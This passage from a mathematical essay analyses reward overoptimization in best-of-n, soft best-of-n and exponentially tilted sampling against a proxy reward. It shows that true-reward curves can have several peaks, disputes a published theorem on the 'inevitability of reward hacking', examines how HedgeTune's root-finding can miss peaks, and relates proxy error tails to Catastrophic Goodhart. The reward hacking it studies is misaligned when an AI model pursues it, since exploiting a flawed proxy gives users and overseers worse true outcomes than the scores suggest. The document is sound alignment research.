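The four terms alternate in sign, so the sequence of coefficients has three sign changes. Descartes' rule therefore allows up to three zeros in both examples, but only the widely separated windows produce all three. *When does OMP achieve exact recovery with continuous dictionaries?* (2019), a signal-processing paper, quotes the rule in this form, for sums of positive numbers raised to a variable power.

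Stopping at the first sample that doesn't help would give n = 26, which happens to be the higher of the two peaks here. A small change to Q would make it the lower one. If the upper window extends from 0.999 to 0.99999, the first peak is still 0.73 at n = 26, but V then falls to 0.30 and climbs to 0.95 near n = 4,650, long after the rule would have stopped.

A second peak also causes trouble for HedgeTune, the tuning algorithm of Khalaf and colleagues. It treats n as a continuous variable and looks for a value at which the slope of V is zero:

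∫ Q(u)(1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

Khalaf and colleagues solve this equation with standard root-finding methods, reasoning that V has at most one peak. With the original widely separated windows, the equation holds near n = 26, 270 and 2,560. A solver that starts close to 270 could return that root as the best n, even though it is the low point between two peaks.

Yano and colleagues classify a curve by its two ends alone, so their classification would not reveal the problem. The curve with two peaks rises at first and eventually approaches zero, as an ordinary curve with one peak does, so both fall into the same class.

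### Smoothing on a logarithmic axis

The distance between the windows matters because V is a smoothed version of Q. We can see this by describing each response by x = −log(−log u) instead of u. Near the top of the ranking, −log u almost equals 1 − u, so x is close to log(1/(1 − u)). The 99th percentile is at x = 4.6 and the 99.9th at x = 6.9, and each further tenfold cut in 1 − u adds another 2.3.

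The winner's x is below t when all n draws have u below exp(−e⁻ᵗ). This has probability

exp(−n e⁻ᵗ) = exp(−e^(−(t − log n))),

which is the standard Gumbel distribution shifted by log n. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve that often describes the maximum of many random values. Its standard deviation is π/√6, or 1.28. In terms of x, the winner's position is therefore log n plus a random amount whose distribution doesn't depend on n.

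Gui and colleagues use an approximate form of the same fact. If U is the winner's quantile, then for large n, n(1 − U) is approximately exponential with mean 1, and minus the logarithm of such a variable has a Gumbel distribution.

So on a log n axis, V is Q averaged under a Gumbel density of fixed width. Increasing n shifts the density toward higher scores without narrowing it. Its standard deviation is 1.28, which corresponds to a factor of about 3.6 in n, and bends in Q that are closer together than this tend to merge. In the example with two peaks, the gap between the windows spans a factor of 10 in 1 − u, or 1.8 standard deviations. In the example with one peak, the gap runs from the top 5% to the top 3%, a factor of 1.7, or 0.4 standard deviations.

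For two very narrow windows, we can calculate exactly when the peaks must merge. A narrow window at quantile u contributes a multiple of n exp(−nt) to V, where t = −log u. Two such windows give

V(n) = A n exp(−n t₁) + B n exp(−n t₂), with t₁ < t₂,

where A and B are positive and depend on the size of each window. Treating n as continuous, the slope of V can be zero only between n = 1/t₂ and n = 1/t₁, and only where

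log((1 − n t₁)/(n t₂ − 1)) + n(t₂ − t₁) = log(B/A).

The left side starts at plus infinity and ends at minus infinity. If t₂/t₁ is at most 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83, its derivative shows that it never rises in between. In that case it equals log(B/A) only once, so V has a single peak whatever the sizes of the windows. Above that ratio, some window sizes give two peaks. For example, narrow windows at the top 1% and the top 0.2% (a ratio of 5) always produce a single peak, while windows at the top 1% and the top 0.1% (a ratio of 10) can produce two.

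Smoothing also reduces the height of the peaks that remain. Suppose Q follows a sine wave in x and completes one cycle each time −log u shrinks by a fixed factor. V then follows a sine wave in log n with the same period, but with smaller swings:

| Factor per cycle | Swing of V relative to Q |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6% |
| 100 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 57% |

The ratio is √(πa/sinh(πa)), where a is 2π divided by the logarithm of the factor. The widely separated windows repeat roughly every factor of 100, which is why V still swings between 0.28 and about 0.7 in that example. A wave that continues to the top has infinitely many turning points and unbounded variation. V then also has infinitely many turning points, so best-of-n by itself does not limit the number of peaks.

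The same smoothing makes it hard to work backward from V to Q. In principle, exact values of V at every n would determine Q, apart from changes too small to affect any average. Substituting t = −log u gives

V(n)/n = ∫₀^∞ Q(e⁻ᵗ) exp(−nt) dt,

which is a Laplace transform, and Laplace transforms have a unique inverse. But small errors in V can produce large errors in the recovered Q. *Separation-free exponential fitting with structured noise* (2025), a paper on equations similar to those for heat flow, discusses how much detail survives. With ordinary noise, the smallest distance that one can resolve on the logarithmic axis is roughly proportional to 1/log(signal-to-noise ratio). Resolving details half as far apart therefore requires squaring the signal-to-noise ratio. A measured V may be enough to show that Q bends, but it gives only a blurred picture of where and how sharply.

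### Plateaus in the middle of the curve

The Laplace formula also shows why V cannot be constant over an interval of n and then change. If Q is bounded, the integral converges for every complex n with a positive real part and is analytic there, meaning that it has a power series around every point. An analytic function that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere. If V is constant, Q must be constant too, because the Laplace transform has a unique inverse.

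n is a whole number, and V could take the same value at two neighboring values of n without being constant. The proof of the shape-transfer theorem shows that if Q isn't constant and has k turning points, D has at most k zeros, so adding a sample can leave V unchanged at most k times. If Q is increasing, every added sample raises V.

Approximate plateaus are easy to produce. Suppose Q is 1 within the top 0.001%, 0.5 from there down to the 90th percentile, and 0 below that. V is 0.498 at n = 50 and 0.505 at n = 1,000, so on a plot it would appear to have levelled off. But it reaches 0.55 at n = 10,000 and 0.82 at n = 100,000, and eventually approaches 1. The plateau lasts as long as the Gumbel bell fits inside the flat part of Q.

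A curve can also level off permanently. If Q has bounded variation, it approaches a limit at the top of the ranking, and V approaches the same limit as n grows. The gap at n is ∫ uⁿ dQ(u), which goes to zero. But a curve that looks flat over a measured range could be near this limit or only halfway up, as in the example above.

### Defects too rare to see

Suppose two calibration curves agree everywhere except in the top δ of the ranking, and all true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The two versions of V differ only through runs in which the winner comes from the top δ. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, so

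|V(n) − V′(n)| ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ nδ.

For rewards with a different range, the bound scales in proportion to the width of the range. No smaller bound works in general, because the difference is exactly 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ when one curve is 1 and the other is 0 throughout the top δ.

A defect in the top δ therefore barely affects V until n approaches 1/δ, as in the earlier example with one worthless response in every thousand. In the example with two peaks, the upper window lies within the top 0.1%, so it can change V by at most 2.6 percentage points at n = 26, where V has its first peak.

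Gui and colleagues prove a similar bound for rare scoring errors of any kind. Suppose a reward model gives each response a faulty score with probability ε, independently of the others, and compare it with a fault-free version. If both versions score the same n responses, they choose the same winner unless a response gets a faulty score. Their expected true rewards therefore differ by at most nε, whatever the faulty scores are. Halving ε allows n to double without loosening this bound.

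Experiments usually estimate V from a fixed pool of K responses to each prompt. Let r₁, …, r_K be the true rewards of these responses, ordered from lowest proxy score to highest. If we draw n different responses at random, best-of-n selects the one at rank j when the sample contains it and n − 1 of the j − 1 responses below it. This has probability C(j−1, n−1)/C(K, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The average of the rewards, weighted by these probabilities, is an unbiased estimate of V(n) for every n up to K.

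For a pool of five with true rewards 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 in ranked order, the estimates for n = 1 to 5 are 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Both the rewards and the estimated curve rise once and fall once. Gui and colleagues prove that the estimated curve never has more turning points than the list of rewards in ranked order, because the binomial weights are also totally positive. With several prompts, the same limit applies using the average reward at each rank.

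Every turn in such a curve therefore matches a turn in the data, but that turn may be due to chance. The risk is greatest near n = K, where the estimate depends on very few responses. At n = K, it uses only the top-scoring response to each prompt.

Because of the bound for the top δ, measuring V with a finite pool cannot rule out a later fall. For any pool size K and any tolerance γ, set δ = γ/K and replace Q in the top δ of the ranking with Q's average over the rest of the ranking. V then changes by at most γ for every n up to K, but as n grows further it approaches that average, which is also the base policy's average under the new curve.

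With K = 512 and a tolerance of one percentage point, δ is about 1 in 51,000. The same construction also works in reverse. If the top δ contains only perfect responses, a curve that falls until n = K eventually rises to the highest possible reward.

The stopping rule has the same weakness, because no finite pool is enough to confirm that Q is single-peaked over the full range of scores. Ruling out further peaks requires an assumption about the highest scores, such as a particular form for the proxy's errors.

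## Why a likelihood-ratio order is not enough

A best-of-n curve can have two peaks, as the example with two windows of correct responses showed. But Khalaf and colleagues published a theorem that implies it can't. The theorem assumes that stronger optimization favors higher proxy scores in likelihood-ratio order, and it assumes almost nothing about the true reward. Its proof has a gap, and its conclusion is false. A correct version needs a condition on the calibration curve, and usually a condition on the policies stronger than likelihood-ratio order.

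### The theorem and its proof

Let x be the proxy quantile of the selected response and p_θ(x) its density when the strength of optimization is θ. The true-reward curve is then V(θ) = ∫ Q(x) p_θ(x) dx. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- For any θ₁ < θ₂, the ratio p_θ₂(x)/p_θ₁(x) strictly increases with x. This is the strict form of total positivity of order 2.
- The relative growth rate of the density, ψ(x, θ) = ∂ log p_θ(x)/∂θ, is continuous and strictly increasing in x. Statisticians call ψ the score function, but it has nothing to do with the proxy's scores.
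- The true reward is bounded, non-negative and not zero everywhere.

The conclusion is that V only rises, only falls, or has exactly one interior extremum, which is either a peak or a valley. Khalaf and colleagues call this the inevitability of reward hacking, although a curve that only rises would also satisfy it.

The second assumption implies the first, as Orrillo proves, because the logarithm of the ratio is the integral of ψ from θ₁ to θ₂. The third assumption barely restricts Q, because we can make any bounded reward non-negative by adding a constant, which adds the same constant to V and leaves the shape of the curve unchanged. If the theorem were correct, it would therefore apply to every bounded true reward, however irregular.

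The proof starts from the slope of V,

V′(θ) = ∫ Q(x) ψ(x, θ) p_θ(x) dx.

The density always integrates to 1, so its growth rate ψ averages to zero. Since ψ increases with x, it is negative at low quantiles and positive at high ones. Q is never negative, so for each fixed θ the product Qψ changes sign at most once, from negative to positive. These steps are correct. The proof then applies Karlin's theorem with p_θ as the kernel and concludes that V′ changes sign at most once as θ varies.

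That last step fails because Karlin's theorem applies to the average of a fixed function, and Qψ changes with θ. For best-of-n, ψ is 1/n + log u, which changes sign at u = exp(−1/n). This point moves up the ranking as n grows, from 0.37 at n = 1 to 0.90 at n = 10 and 0.99 at n = 100, and the responses it passes switch from raising the slope of V to lowering it. If Q has several bumps, V′ can change sign several times.

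Karlin's theorem also preserves the order of the signs, so if it applied to Qψ, V′ could change only from negative to positive. V could then have a valley but never a peak, which would rule out the rise and fall that the theorem is supposed to explain. Khalaf and colleagues' own example, however, has a peak. For a true reward proportional to x¹²(1 − x), scaled to a maximum of 1, the average under best-of-n is 0.19 for a single draw, 0.68 at n = 12 and 0.27 at n = 100.

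They repeated the result without correction in their slides for NeurIPS 2025. There they called a method "greedy" if raising its parameter makes it more likely to choose a response with a higher proxy reward, and stated that the expected true reward of any greedy method has at most one extremum. In September 2026, Wahi still cited the four shapes that follow from the theorem. Gui and colleagues built on the same formulas for best-of-n, but in their shape-transfer theorem the number of turns depends on Q.

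### Two counterexamples

Best-of-n with the two windows meets every assumption. The ratio of two densities, (n₂/n₁)u^(n₂ − n₁), strictly increases with u when n₂ > n₁. The growth rate, 1/n + log u, also strictly increases with u, and the true reward is always 0 or 1. Yet V has two interior peaks, near n = 26 and n = 2,560, and a valley between them near n = 270.

No stronger condition on the policies alone could make the theorem hold, because the best-of-n kernel is already totally positive of every order. The example also shows that exponential tilting can produce two peaks. The best-of-n density is n exp((n − 1) log u), so best-of-n is the same as tilting with log u as the proxy reward and β = n − 1.

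The extra turns in this example come from Q, which has three turning points of its own. But a single-peaked Q does not guarantee a single peak either, if the policies satisfy only the likelihood-ratio order. Suppose there are three responses with low, middle and high proxy scores and true rewards 0, 1 and 0. V is then the probability of the middle response. Here are five policies in order of increasing strength:

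| Policy | Middle/low odds | High/middle odds | P(low) | P(middle) = V | P(high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.784 | 0.196 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.052 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 1.5 | 0.265 | 0.294 | 0.441 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.51 | 0.038 | 0.383 | 0.579 |
| 5 | 11.1 | 5 | 0.015 | 0.164 | 0.821 |

Both odds rise at every step, so each step shifts probability toward higher-scoring responses. Yet V rises, falls, rises and falls again. The steps to policies 2 and 4 raise V because they mainly replace the low response with the middle one. The steps to policies 3 and 5 lower V because they mainly make the high response more likely. The likelihood-ratio order allows these two kinds of step to alternate.

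The theorem concerns a continuous parameter, so we can join the five policies by a smooth path along which both odds keep rising. The difference in ψ between neighboring responses is the rate at which their log odds grow, so ψ increases with the proxy score everywhere on the path.

The five policies lack total positivity of order 3, as policies 2, 3 and 4 show. Dividing each row of their probabilities by its first entry leaves the sign of the determinant unchanged. The rows become (1, 1, 0.11), (1, 1.11, 1.665) and (1, 10, 15.1), and their determinant is about −12.3.

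Each step in the table multiplies the probabilities by an increasing function of the proxy score, but the function differs from step to step. If every step used the same function w, the result after k steps would be π₀ exp(k log w), which is exponential tilting and has every order. Such alternation is therefore a risk mainly when a procedure changes its selection rule along the way, for example when someone sweeps through settings by adjusting two parameters in turn.

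### Conditions that limit the number of turns

A density of order 2 gives an increasing V when Q is increasing, and one of order 3 gives a single-peaked V when Q is single-peaked. To handle any number of turns, we need to apply Karlin's theorem to a fixed function.

Let F_θ(x) be the probability that the selected response has a quantile of at most x. Integrating by parts gives V(θ) = Q(1) − ∫ F_θ(x) dQ(x), and so

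V′(θ) = ∫ (−∂F_θ(x)/∂θ) dQ(x).

The kernel −∂F_θ(x)/∂θ is the rate at which probability moves from below x to above x as θ increases. The changes in Q do not depend on θ, so θ affects V only through this kernel. If Q has k turning points and the kernel is totally positive of order k + 1, V has at most k turning points. Order 1 means only that probability never moves downward, which is first-order stochastic dominance, so V has no turning points when Q is increasing. When Q has a single peak, order 2 ensures that V has at most one turning point.

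For best-of-n with n treated as continuous, F is uⁿ and the kernel is −log u · exp(n log u), which is totally positive of every order. This kernel is the continuous counterpart of uⁿ(1 − u), the weight for adding one more sample.

Khalaf and colleagues' best-of-Poisson method also passes the test. Best-of-n allows only whole numbers of samples, so its KL divergence moves in jumps. Best-of-Poisson smooths these out by randomizing the number of samples. It draws one response, adds a random number of further draws from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and keeps the response with the highest proxy reward. The average number of samples is μ + 1. All the draws fall below quantile x with probability

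F_μ(x) = x exp(−μ(1 − x)),

where the factor x comes from the compulsory draw and the exponential averages over the number of extra draws. The kernel is therefore

−∂F_μ(x)/∂μ = x(1 − x) exp(−μ(1 − x)).

This is exp(μx) multiplied by a positive function of x and a positive function of μ, so it is totally positive of every order. Best-of-Poisson never has more turning points than Q. With the two windows, it has as many as Q. V peaks at 0.72 near μ = 26, falls to 0.28 near μ = 270 and peaks again at 0.70 near μ = 2,560. The density (1 + μx) exp(−μ(1 − x)) satisfies all three assumptions of the original theorem, so this case is another counterexample to the theorem.

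Sometimes the density is easier to check than the kernel, and a strictly totally positive density of order r always gives a kernel of order r − 1. The proof uses cut-offs c₁ < … < c_j, settings θ₀ < … < θ_j, and a determinant with one row per setting, whose columns are 1 and the probabilities of exceeding c₁, …, c_j. Subtracting from each column except the last the one to its right turns the columns into the probabilities of adjacent bands of x, so the determinant is positive if the density has order j + 1.

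If we return to the original columns and subtract neighboring rows instead, we eliminate the column of ones and get a smaller determinant with the same positive sign. Its entries are the changes in these probabilities from one setting to the next. A classical lemma of Fekete's extends this positivity from consecutive steps to any selection of steps. The changes therefore form a totally positive kernel of one order lower than the density, and letting the steps shrink gives −∂F_θ(x)/∂θ.

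If Q has k turning points, strict total positivity of order k + 2 ensures that V has at most k. The likelihood-ratio order is this condition for k = 0.

### Exponential tilting

Under exponential tilting, V(β) is the average of g(r), where g(r) is the mean true reward of responses with proxy reward r. Since r and u rank the responses in the same order, g has the same turning points as Q.

The exponential kernel is strictly totally positive of every order, so by the argument with cut-offs, V has no more turning points than g. Descartes' rule shows that V crosses each horizontal level at most as often as g does, but that alone doesn't limit the number of turning points.

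The slope of V has a simple form. Write t for the true reward of a response. Differentiating the tilted probabilities gives

∂π_β(y)/∂β = π_β(y) (r(y) − E_β[r]),

where E_β is the average under the tilted policy. Multiplying by t(y) and adding up over responses gives

V′(β) = E_β[t r] − E_β[t] E_β[r] = Cov_β(t, r).

More tilting helps exactly when true and proxy reward are positively correlated among the responses that the current tilted policy produces. A positive correlation under the base policy guarantees only that the first small step of tilting helps. In the earlier example with true rewards 0, 7 and 2, the covariance is 0.67 at β = 0, zero at the peak near β = 0.5 and −0.46 at β = log 3.

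### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n lies between best-of-n and exponential tilting. It draws n responses and selects one with probability proportional to exp(λr), where λ now acts as an inverse temperature. At λ = 0 it returns a random draw from the base policy, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-n. If n grows while λ stays fixed, it approaches the tilted policy.

In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) write the soft best-of-n policy as π₀(y) exp(λr(y)) divided by a factor Z. Z depends on y, because y contributes to the total weight along with the other n − 1 candidates. The policy is therefore not an exponential tilting of π₀, and the total positivity of the exponential kernel does not carry over. Aminian and colleagues derive bounds on the KL divergence and on how far the true reward falls short of the best achievable value, but these bounds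 don't limit how many times the curve changes direction. Khalaf and colleagues note that their guarantee of a single extremum does not extend to soft best-of-n.

One part of the theory does survive. For a given set of n candidates, changing λ tilts a distribution over just those candidates, so the slope of V is

V′(λ) = E[Cov(t, r among the n candidates)],

where the covariance uses the selection probabilities and the outer average is over random sets of candidates. If Q is increasing, the average covariance is never negative, and V never falls as λ grows.

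A single-peaked Q offers no such guarantee. Each set of candidates then gives a single-peaked curve on average, but the peaks are at different values of λ, and a sum of single-peaked curves can have a valley. Take n = 2 and three equally likely responses with proxy rewards 0, 1 and 11 and true rewards 0, 1 and 0. Of two candidates whose proxy rewards differ by d, the higher-scoring one wins with probability (1 + tanh(λd/2))/2. Adding up the possible pairs gives

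V(λ) = 1/3 + (tanh(λ/2) − tanh(5λ))/9.

V starts at 0.333, falls to 0.248 near λ = 0.37, then climbs back toward 0.333. The harm comes first because the high response scores 10 more than the middle one, so a small λ is enough to make it beat the middle one. The benefit comes later because the middle response scores only 1 more than the low one and needs a much larger λ to beat it reliably. With the same rewards, V only falls under the fully tilted policy.

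Using quantiles as scores, as Khalaf and colleagues do, shrinks this effect but does not remove it. Let Q be 0 below the 10th percentile, 1 from there to the 65th and 0.5 above that. With n = 2, V starts at 0.725, falls to 0.699 near λ = 12 and then rises to 0.701, the value for ordinary best-of-2. We can confirm this small rise without computing the curve. When λ is large, changing it affects the choice only in pairs with nearly equal scores. Integrating over these pairs shows that the slope of V has the same sign as Q(1) − Q(0), which is positive here. V therefore approaches 0.701 from below, and since it starts above 0.701, it must fall below that value before rising.

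### The four shapes and the ends of the curve

Khalaf and colleagues use the slopes of the calibration curve at its two ends to predict which of the four shapes V will have. A positive slope at u = 0 supposedly means that V rises at first, and a negative slope at u = 1 that it falls at the end. Opposite signs would give one peak or one valley, and matching signs would give a steady gain or loss.

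The prediction for the upper end is right whenever the slope there is not zero, because for large n the winner comes from the top of the ranking. The prediction for the lower end is wrong. Its proof assumes that the weakest policy is concentrated near u = 0, but best-of-n starts at n = 1, where the quantile is uniform. The policy would be concentrated near u = 0 if n could shrink toward zero.

The actual starting direction depends on the whole of Q:

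V(2) − V(1) = ∫ u(1 − u) dQ(u) = 2 Cov(Q(u), u),

with u uniform between 0 and 1. The weight u(1 − u) is largest at the median and vanishes at both ends, so the slope of Q at u = 0 has practically no influence. The same integral is the initial slope of best-of-Poisson at μ = 0. Half of it is the initial slope of exponential tilting with u as the proxy reward. All three methods therefore start in the same direction, given by the sign of the correlation between true reward and proxy quantile.

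For example, let Q rise linearly from 0 at u = 0 to 1 at u = 0.1, then fall linearly to 0 at u = 1. Its slopes at the two ends are +10 and about −1.1, so the published table predicts that V rises and then falls. But V drops from 0.50 for a single draw to 0.37 for best-of-2. Since Q is single-peaked, V keeps falling from there. If we turn this Q upside down, the table predicts that V falls and then rises, but V only rises.

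The two-window example doesn't fit the table either. Q has zero slope at both ends, and both of the table's one-directional cases include zero slopes, so the curve counts as both a steady gain and a steady loss.

With the right test for the starting direction, the two ends do determine the shape of a best-of-n curve, provided that Q has at most one turning point:

| Correlation of Q(u) with u | Q near the top of the ranking | Shape of V |
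|---|---|---|
| Positive | Rising | Steady gain |
| Positive | Falling | Rise, then fall |
| Negative | Rising | Fall, then rise |
| Negative | Falling | Steady loss |

### What HedgeTune finds

HedgeTune, which looks for a setting where the slope of V is zero, relies on the theorem's promise of a single extremum. Khalaf and colleagues present it as a one-time calibration that needs no access to the model's internals, only a sample of responses with both proxy and true rewards. It converts the proxy rewards into quantiles, then estimates the slope of V at a given θ by the sum

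R(θ) = Σᵢ Q(uᵢ) ψ(uᵢ, θ) p_θ(uᵢ) Δu,

where Δu is the spacing of the quantiles and each Q(uᵢ) is a measured true reward. For best-of-n, HedgeTune rounds the solution of R(θ) = 0 to the nearest whole number. For soft best-of-n, it estimates the slope by simulating sets of candidates and averaging their covariances.

Solving for a point where the slope of V is zero finds the peak if V has one interior peak and no other point with zero slope. If V has two peaks, the answer depends on the solver and where it starts. Bisection, one of the methods Khalaf and colleagues suggest, begins with an interval where the slope has opposite signs at the two ends. It checks the slope at the midpoint, keeps the half where this is still true, and repeats.

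In the two-window example, searching from n = 1 to n = 10,000 gives these results:

| Search | First midpoint | Slope there | Result | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the range of n | about 5,000 | Negative | n ≈ 2,560 | 0.70 |
| Halving the range of log n | 100 | Negative | n ≈ 26 | 0.73 |

The first search next tests n ≈ 2,500, where V is rising, so it discards everything below that, including the higher peak. Here the mistake lowers the result by only 3 percentage points. With the upper window extended to 0.99999, searching on the log scale still returns n ≈ 26 and misses the later peak of 0.95.

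On a narrower range, bisection can fail to find the roots. Between n = 1 and n = 1,000, V has a peak and a valley but is rising at both ends, so its slope has the same sign at both ends and bisection cannot start. Newton's method, the other suggestion, doesn't need a change of sign, but it can converge to the valley.

The soft best-of-n examples are worse because the point of zero slope is a minimum. With the quantile scores, solving for zero slope near λ = 12 gives V = 0.699, below the base policy's 0.725.

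A point where the slope is zero may not be an extremum. In Orrillo's example, the kernel exp(xθ³) has strictly increasing likelihood ratios, but its growth rate 3xθ² is zero for every x at θ = 0. Similarly, tilting with β = 1 + (θ − 1)³ and an increasing Q gives a V that rises throughout but has zero slope at θ = 1. Khalaf and colleagues' second assumption excludes this case because it requires the growth rate to increase strictly with x at every θ. That makes the assumption useful for HedgeTune, though it does not limit the number of peaks.

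For best-of-n, we can use the same paired rewards to estimate V at every n up to the size of the pool and compare the estimates directly, so there is little reason to solve for a zero slope. The comparison finds the highest estimated peak in the measured range even if there are several. For best-of-Poisson and soft best-of-n, we can do the same on a grid of settings, though a coarse grid could miss a narrow peak.

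## Which proxy errors bend the calibration curve, and how often

Every turn in a best-of-n curve comes from a turn in the calibration curve Q, and the turns of Q come from the proxy's errors. In the simplest model, the proxy reward S is the true reward R plus an error ε:

S = R + ε,

where ε is independent of R, so good and bad responses are equally likely to get any given error. Let G(s) be the average true reward of responses with score s. Q is the same curve with scores relabelled as quantiles, so G and Q have the same turning points.

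### When a higher score is always good news

Let p be the density of the error and ψ(x) = −(log p)′(x) its decay rate, the relative rate at which the density falls as x grows. A Gaussian error with variance σ² has ψ(x) = x/σ². A response with true reward r gets the score s only if its error is s − r, so by Bayes' rule

G(s) = E[R p(s − R)] / E[p(s − R)],

where both averages are over the base policy. The derivative of p(s − r) with respect to s is −ψ(s − r) p(s − r). Applying the quotient rule gives the formula of Gui and colleagues for the slope:

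G′(s) = −Cov(R, ψ(s − R) | S = s).

With Gaussian error, this is the variance of true reward among responses with score s, divided by σ², which is never negative.

The same is true of any log-concave error (one whose log-density is concave). Its decay rate ψ never falls, so ψ(s − r) never rises with r. An increasing function and a non-increasing function of the same variable cannot have positive covariance, so G never falls. This holds for every distribution of true reward, so an extra sample never lowers the expected true reward of best-of-n.

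No weaker condition on the error is enough. Suppose true reward takes only two values, a < b. At score s, the odds of b against a are the base policy's odds times p(s − b)/p(s − a). If G never falls for any such pair, then for every d > 0 the difference log p(x + d) − log p(x) never rises with x. Comparing its values at x and x + d gives

log p(x + d) ≥ ½ (log p(x) + log p(x + 2d)),

which, for a continuous density, means that log p is concave. So for any continuous, positive error density that isn't log-concave, some two-valued true reward has a calibration curve that falls somewhere.

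*Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) proves that, with log-concave error, every quantile of the true reward, such as the median, also never decreases as the score rises. Vaeth (2025), in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, credits Milgrom (1981) with the economists' version, in which higher signals are "good news" whatever one believed beforehand. Vaeth also shows that if the error and the true reward both have symmetric, log-concave distributions, scaling up the error moves G(s) closer to the base average at every score, which flattens the curve without bending it.

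### Three tails, three limits

The tail of the error determines where Q ends. Suppose true reward is bounded and the decay rate ψ(x) approaches a limit λ as x grows. Compare two responses with the same very high score, one of which has one more unit of true reward. It needs an error one unit smaller, and the smaller error is about exp(λ) times as likely. Among responses with extreme scores, each reward level r therefore has its base-policy share multiplied by exp(λr), and the average true reward is

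m(λ) = E[R exp(λR)] / E[exp(λR)].

This average equals the base average at λ = 0 and approaches the best reward level as λ grows without limit. Gui and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| Error | Decay rate at high scores | Q at the top | Example: 0/1 reward, base rate 0.5, scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Grows without limit | Best reward level | 1 |
| Laplace, scale b | 1/b | m(1/b), a plateau | 0.73 |
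| Student-t | Shrinks to 0 | Base average | 0.5 |

For a 0/1 reward, the limit is easiest to write in log odds, logit q = log(q/(1 − q)). If μ is the base rate of correct responses, then logit m(λ) = logit μ + λ. A base rate of 0.5 and a Laplace scale of 1 give log odds of 1, which is a probability of 0.73.

In this example, Q reaches its plateau and is exactly 0.73 for every score above 1, the top 34% of the ranking. Best-of-10 is already within one percentage point of that value, so further samples gain almost nothing.

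With Gaussian error, true reward approaches a better limit, but slowly. If true reward is uniform up to its maximum, the remaining gap is about σ/√(2 log n) for large n. Halving the gap requires multiplying log n by four, for instance by going from 100 samples to 100 million.

Student-t errors have heavy tails, which get heavier as the number of degrees of freedom ν falls. With scale σ, the decay rate rises until the error reaches σ√ν and then falls back toward zero. Very large errors therefore tell us little about which response is better. The case ν = 1 is the Cauchy distribution, and for a 0/1 reward with base rate 0.5 and scale 1 we can write Q exactly:

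Q(u) = ½ − sin(2πu) / (2√(4 + sin²(2πu))).

This curve starts at 0.5, falls to 0.28 at the 25th percentile, rises to 0.72 at the 75th and returns to 0.5. It has two turning points because extremely low scores are as uninformative as extremely high ones. V has only one turning point because it rises as soon as a second sample is added. Accuracy peaks at 0.63 with n = 5 and falls to 0.52 at n = 100.

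Gui and colleagues found the best n for three such errors, again with a 0/1 reward and base rate 0.5. It was 5 for ν = 1, 11 for ν = 3 and between 22 and 24 for ν = 5, at scales of both 1 and 3. A rough estimate of the best n is 1 divided by the probability of an error above σ√ν, since Q turns near there. This gives about 4, 11 and 26. The scale σ cancels out of the estimate, so it mostly affects the height of the peak.

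As ν grows, the peak moves to larger n and true reward returns to the base average more slowly. In simulations with up to 512 samples and a uniform true reward, Gui and colleagues saw true reward clearly fall after its peak for every Student-t error with ν between 2.5 and 6. With ν = 30, true reward was still rising at n = 512, although it also approaches the base average in the limit of large n.

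A better proxy can also make the decline in true reward easier to miss, because the peak comes at a larger n. In the same simulations with ν = 2.5, raising the correlation between proxy and true reward from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32.

### A rare heavy-tailed component

A proxy may have Gaussian error on almost every response and heavy-tailed error on a few. If those few are chosen at random, regardless of true reward, the error is still independent of true reward. Its density is (1 − η)p₀ + ηp₁, where p₀ is the Gaussian density, p₁ is the heavy-tailed density, and η is the share of responses with heavy-tailed error. The heavy-tailed part decays more slowly, so at high enough scores nearly every response comes from it. Gui and colleagues prove that Q then returns to the base average for any η above zero.

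A small η only delays this, because the earlier bound limits how much rare scoring errors can change V. For example, suppose a 0/1 reward has base rate 0.5 and the error is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5, except that one response in 10,000 has a Cauchy error with scale 1. Best-of-100 picks a correct response more than 98% of the time. At a million samples, about 100 responses have Cauchy errors, one of them almost certainly has the highest score, and accuracy is about 52%. Without the Cauchy errors, it would be above 99.9%.

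### Catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the real goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that whether the law is weak or strong depends on the tail of the error's distribution.

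In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether a KL penalty prevents the problem. They proved that if proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. To construct such a policy, they pick a threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t, for some constant c.

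Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x ≥ 1, so its average is 2. A new policy then raises the probability of an error above 10,000 from one in 100 million to one in a thousand. The average error rises to about 22, but the KL divergence is only 0.0105 nats, compared with 0.19 nats for best-of-2. Because the new policy moves only 0.1% of the probability, a true reward between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.001. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that the policy gets a huge proxy reward but no more true reward than the base policy.

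They also studied a simpler kind of optimization, which keeps only responses scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true reward, the average true reward returns to the base average as the threshold rises. This result matches the Student-t limit above but doesn't require true reward to be bounded.

An error ε that is independent of the true reward R can make best-of-n overoptimize, but it can't make exact exponential tilting overoptimize as long as the average of exp(βε) is finite. The tilting weight exp(β(R + ε)) is the product of exp(βR) and exp(βε), so whatever the independent error, the tilted policy's average true reward is m(β), which never falls as β grows.

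Whether this average is finite depends on the error distribution. For Gaussian error, it is finite at every β. For Laplace error with scale b, it is finite only when β is below 1/b. As β approaches 1/b, the true reward approaches m(1/b), the same plateau as for best-of-n. For Student-t error, the average is infinite for every β above zero, so the tilted policy does not exist. A real proxy has a highest possible score, which makes the average finite, but most of the KL divergence from tilting may then come from raising the error.

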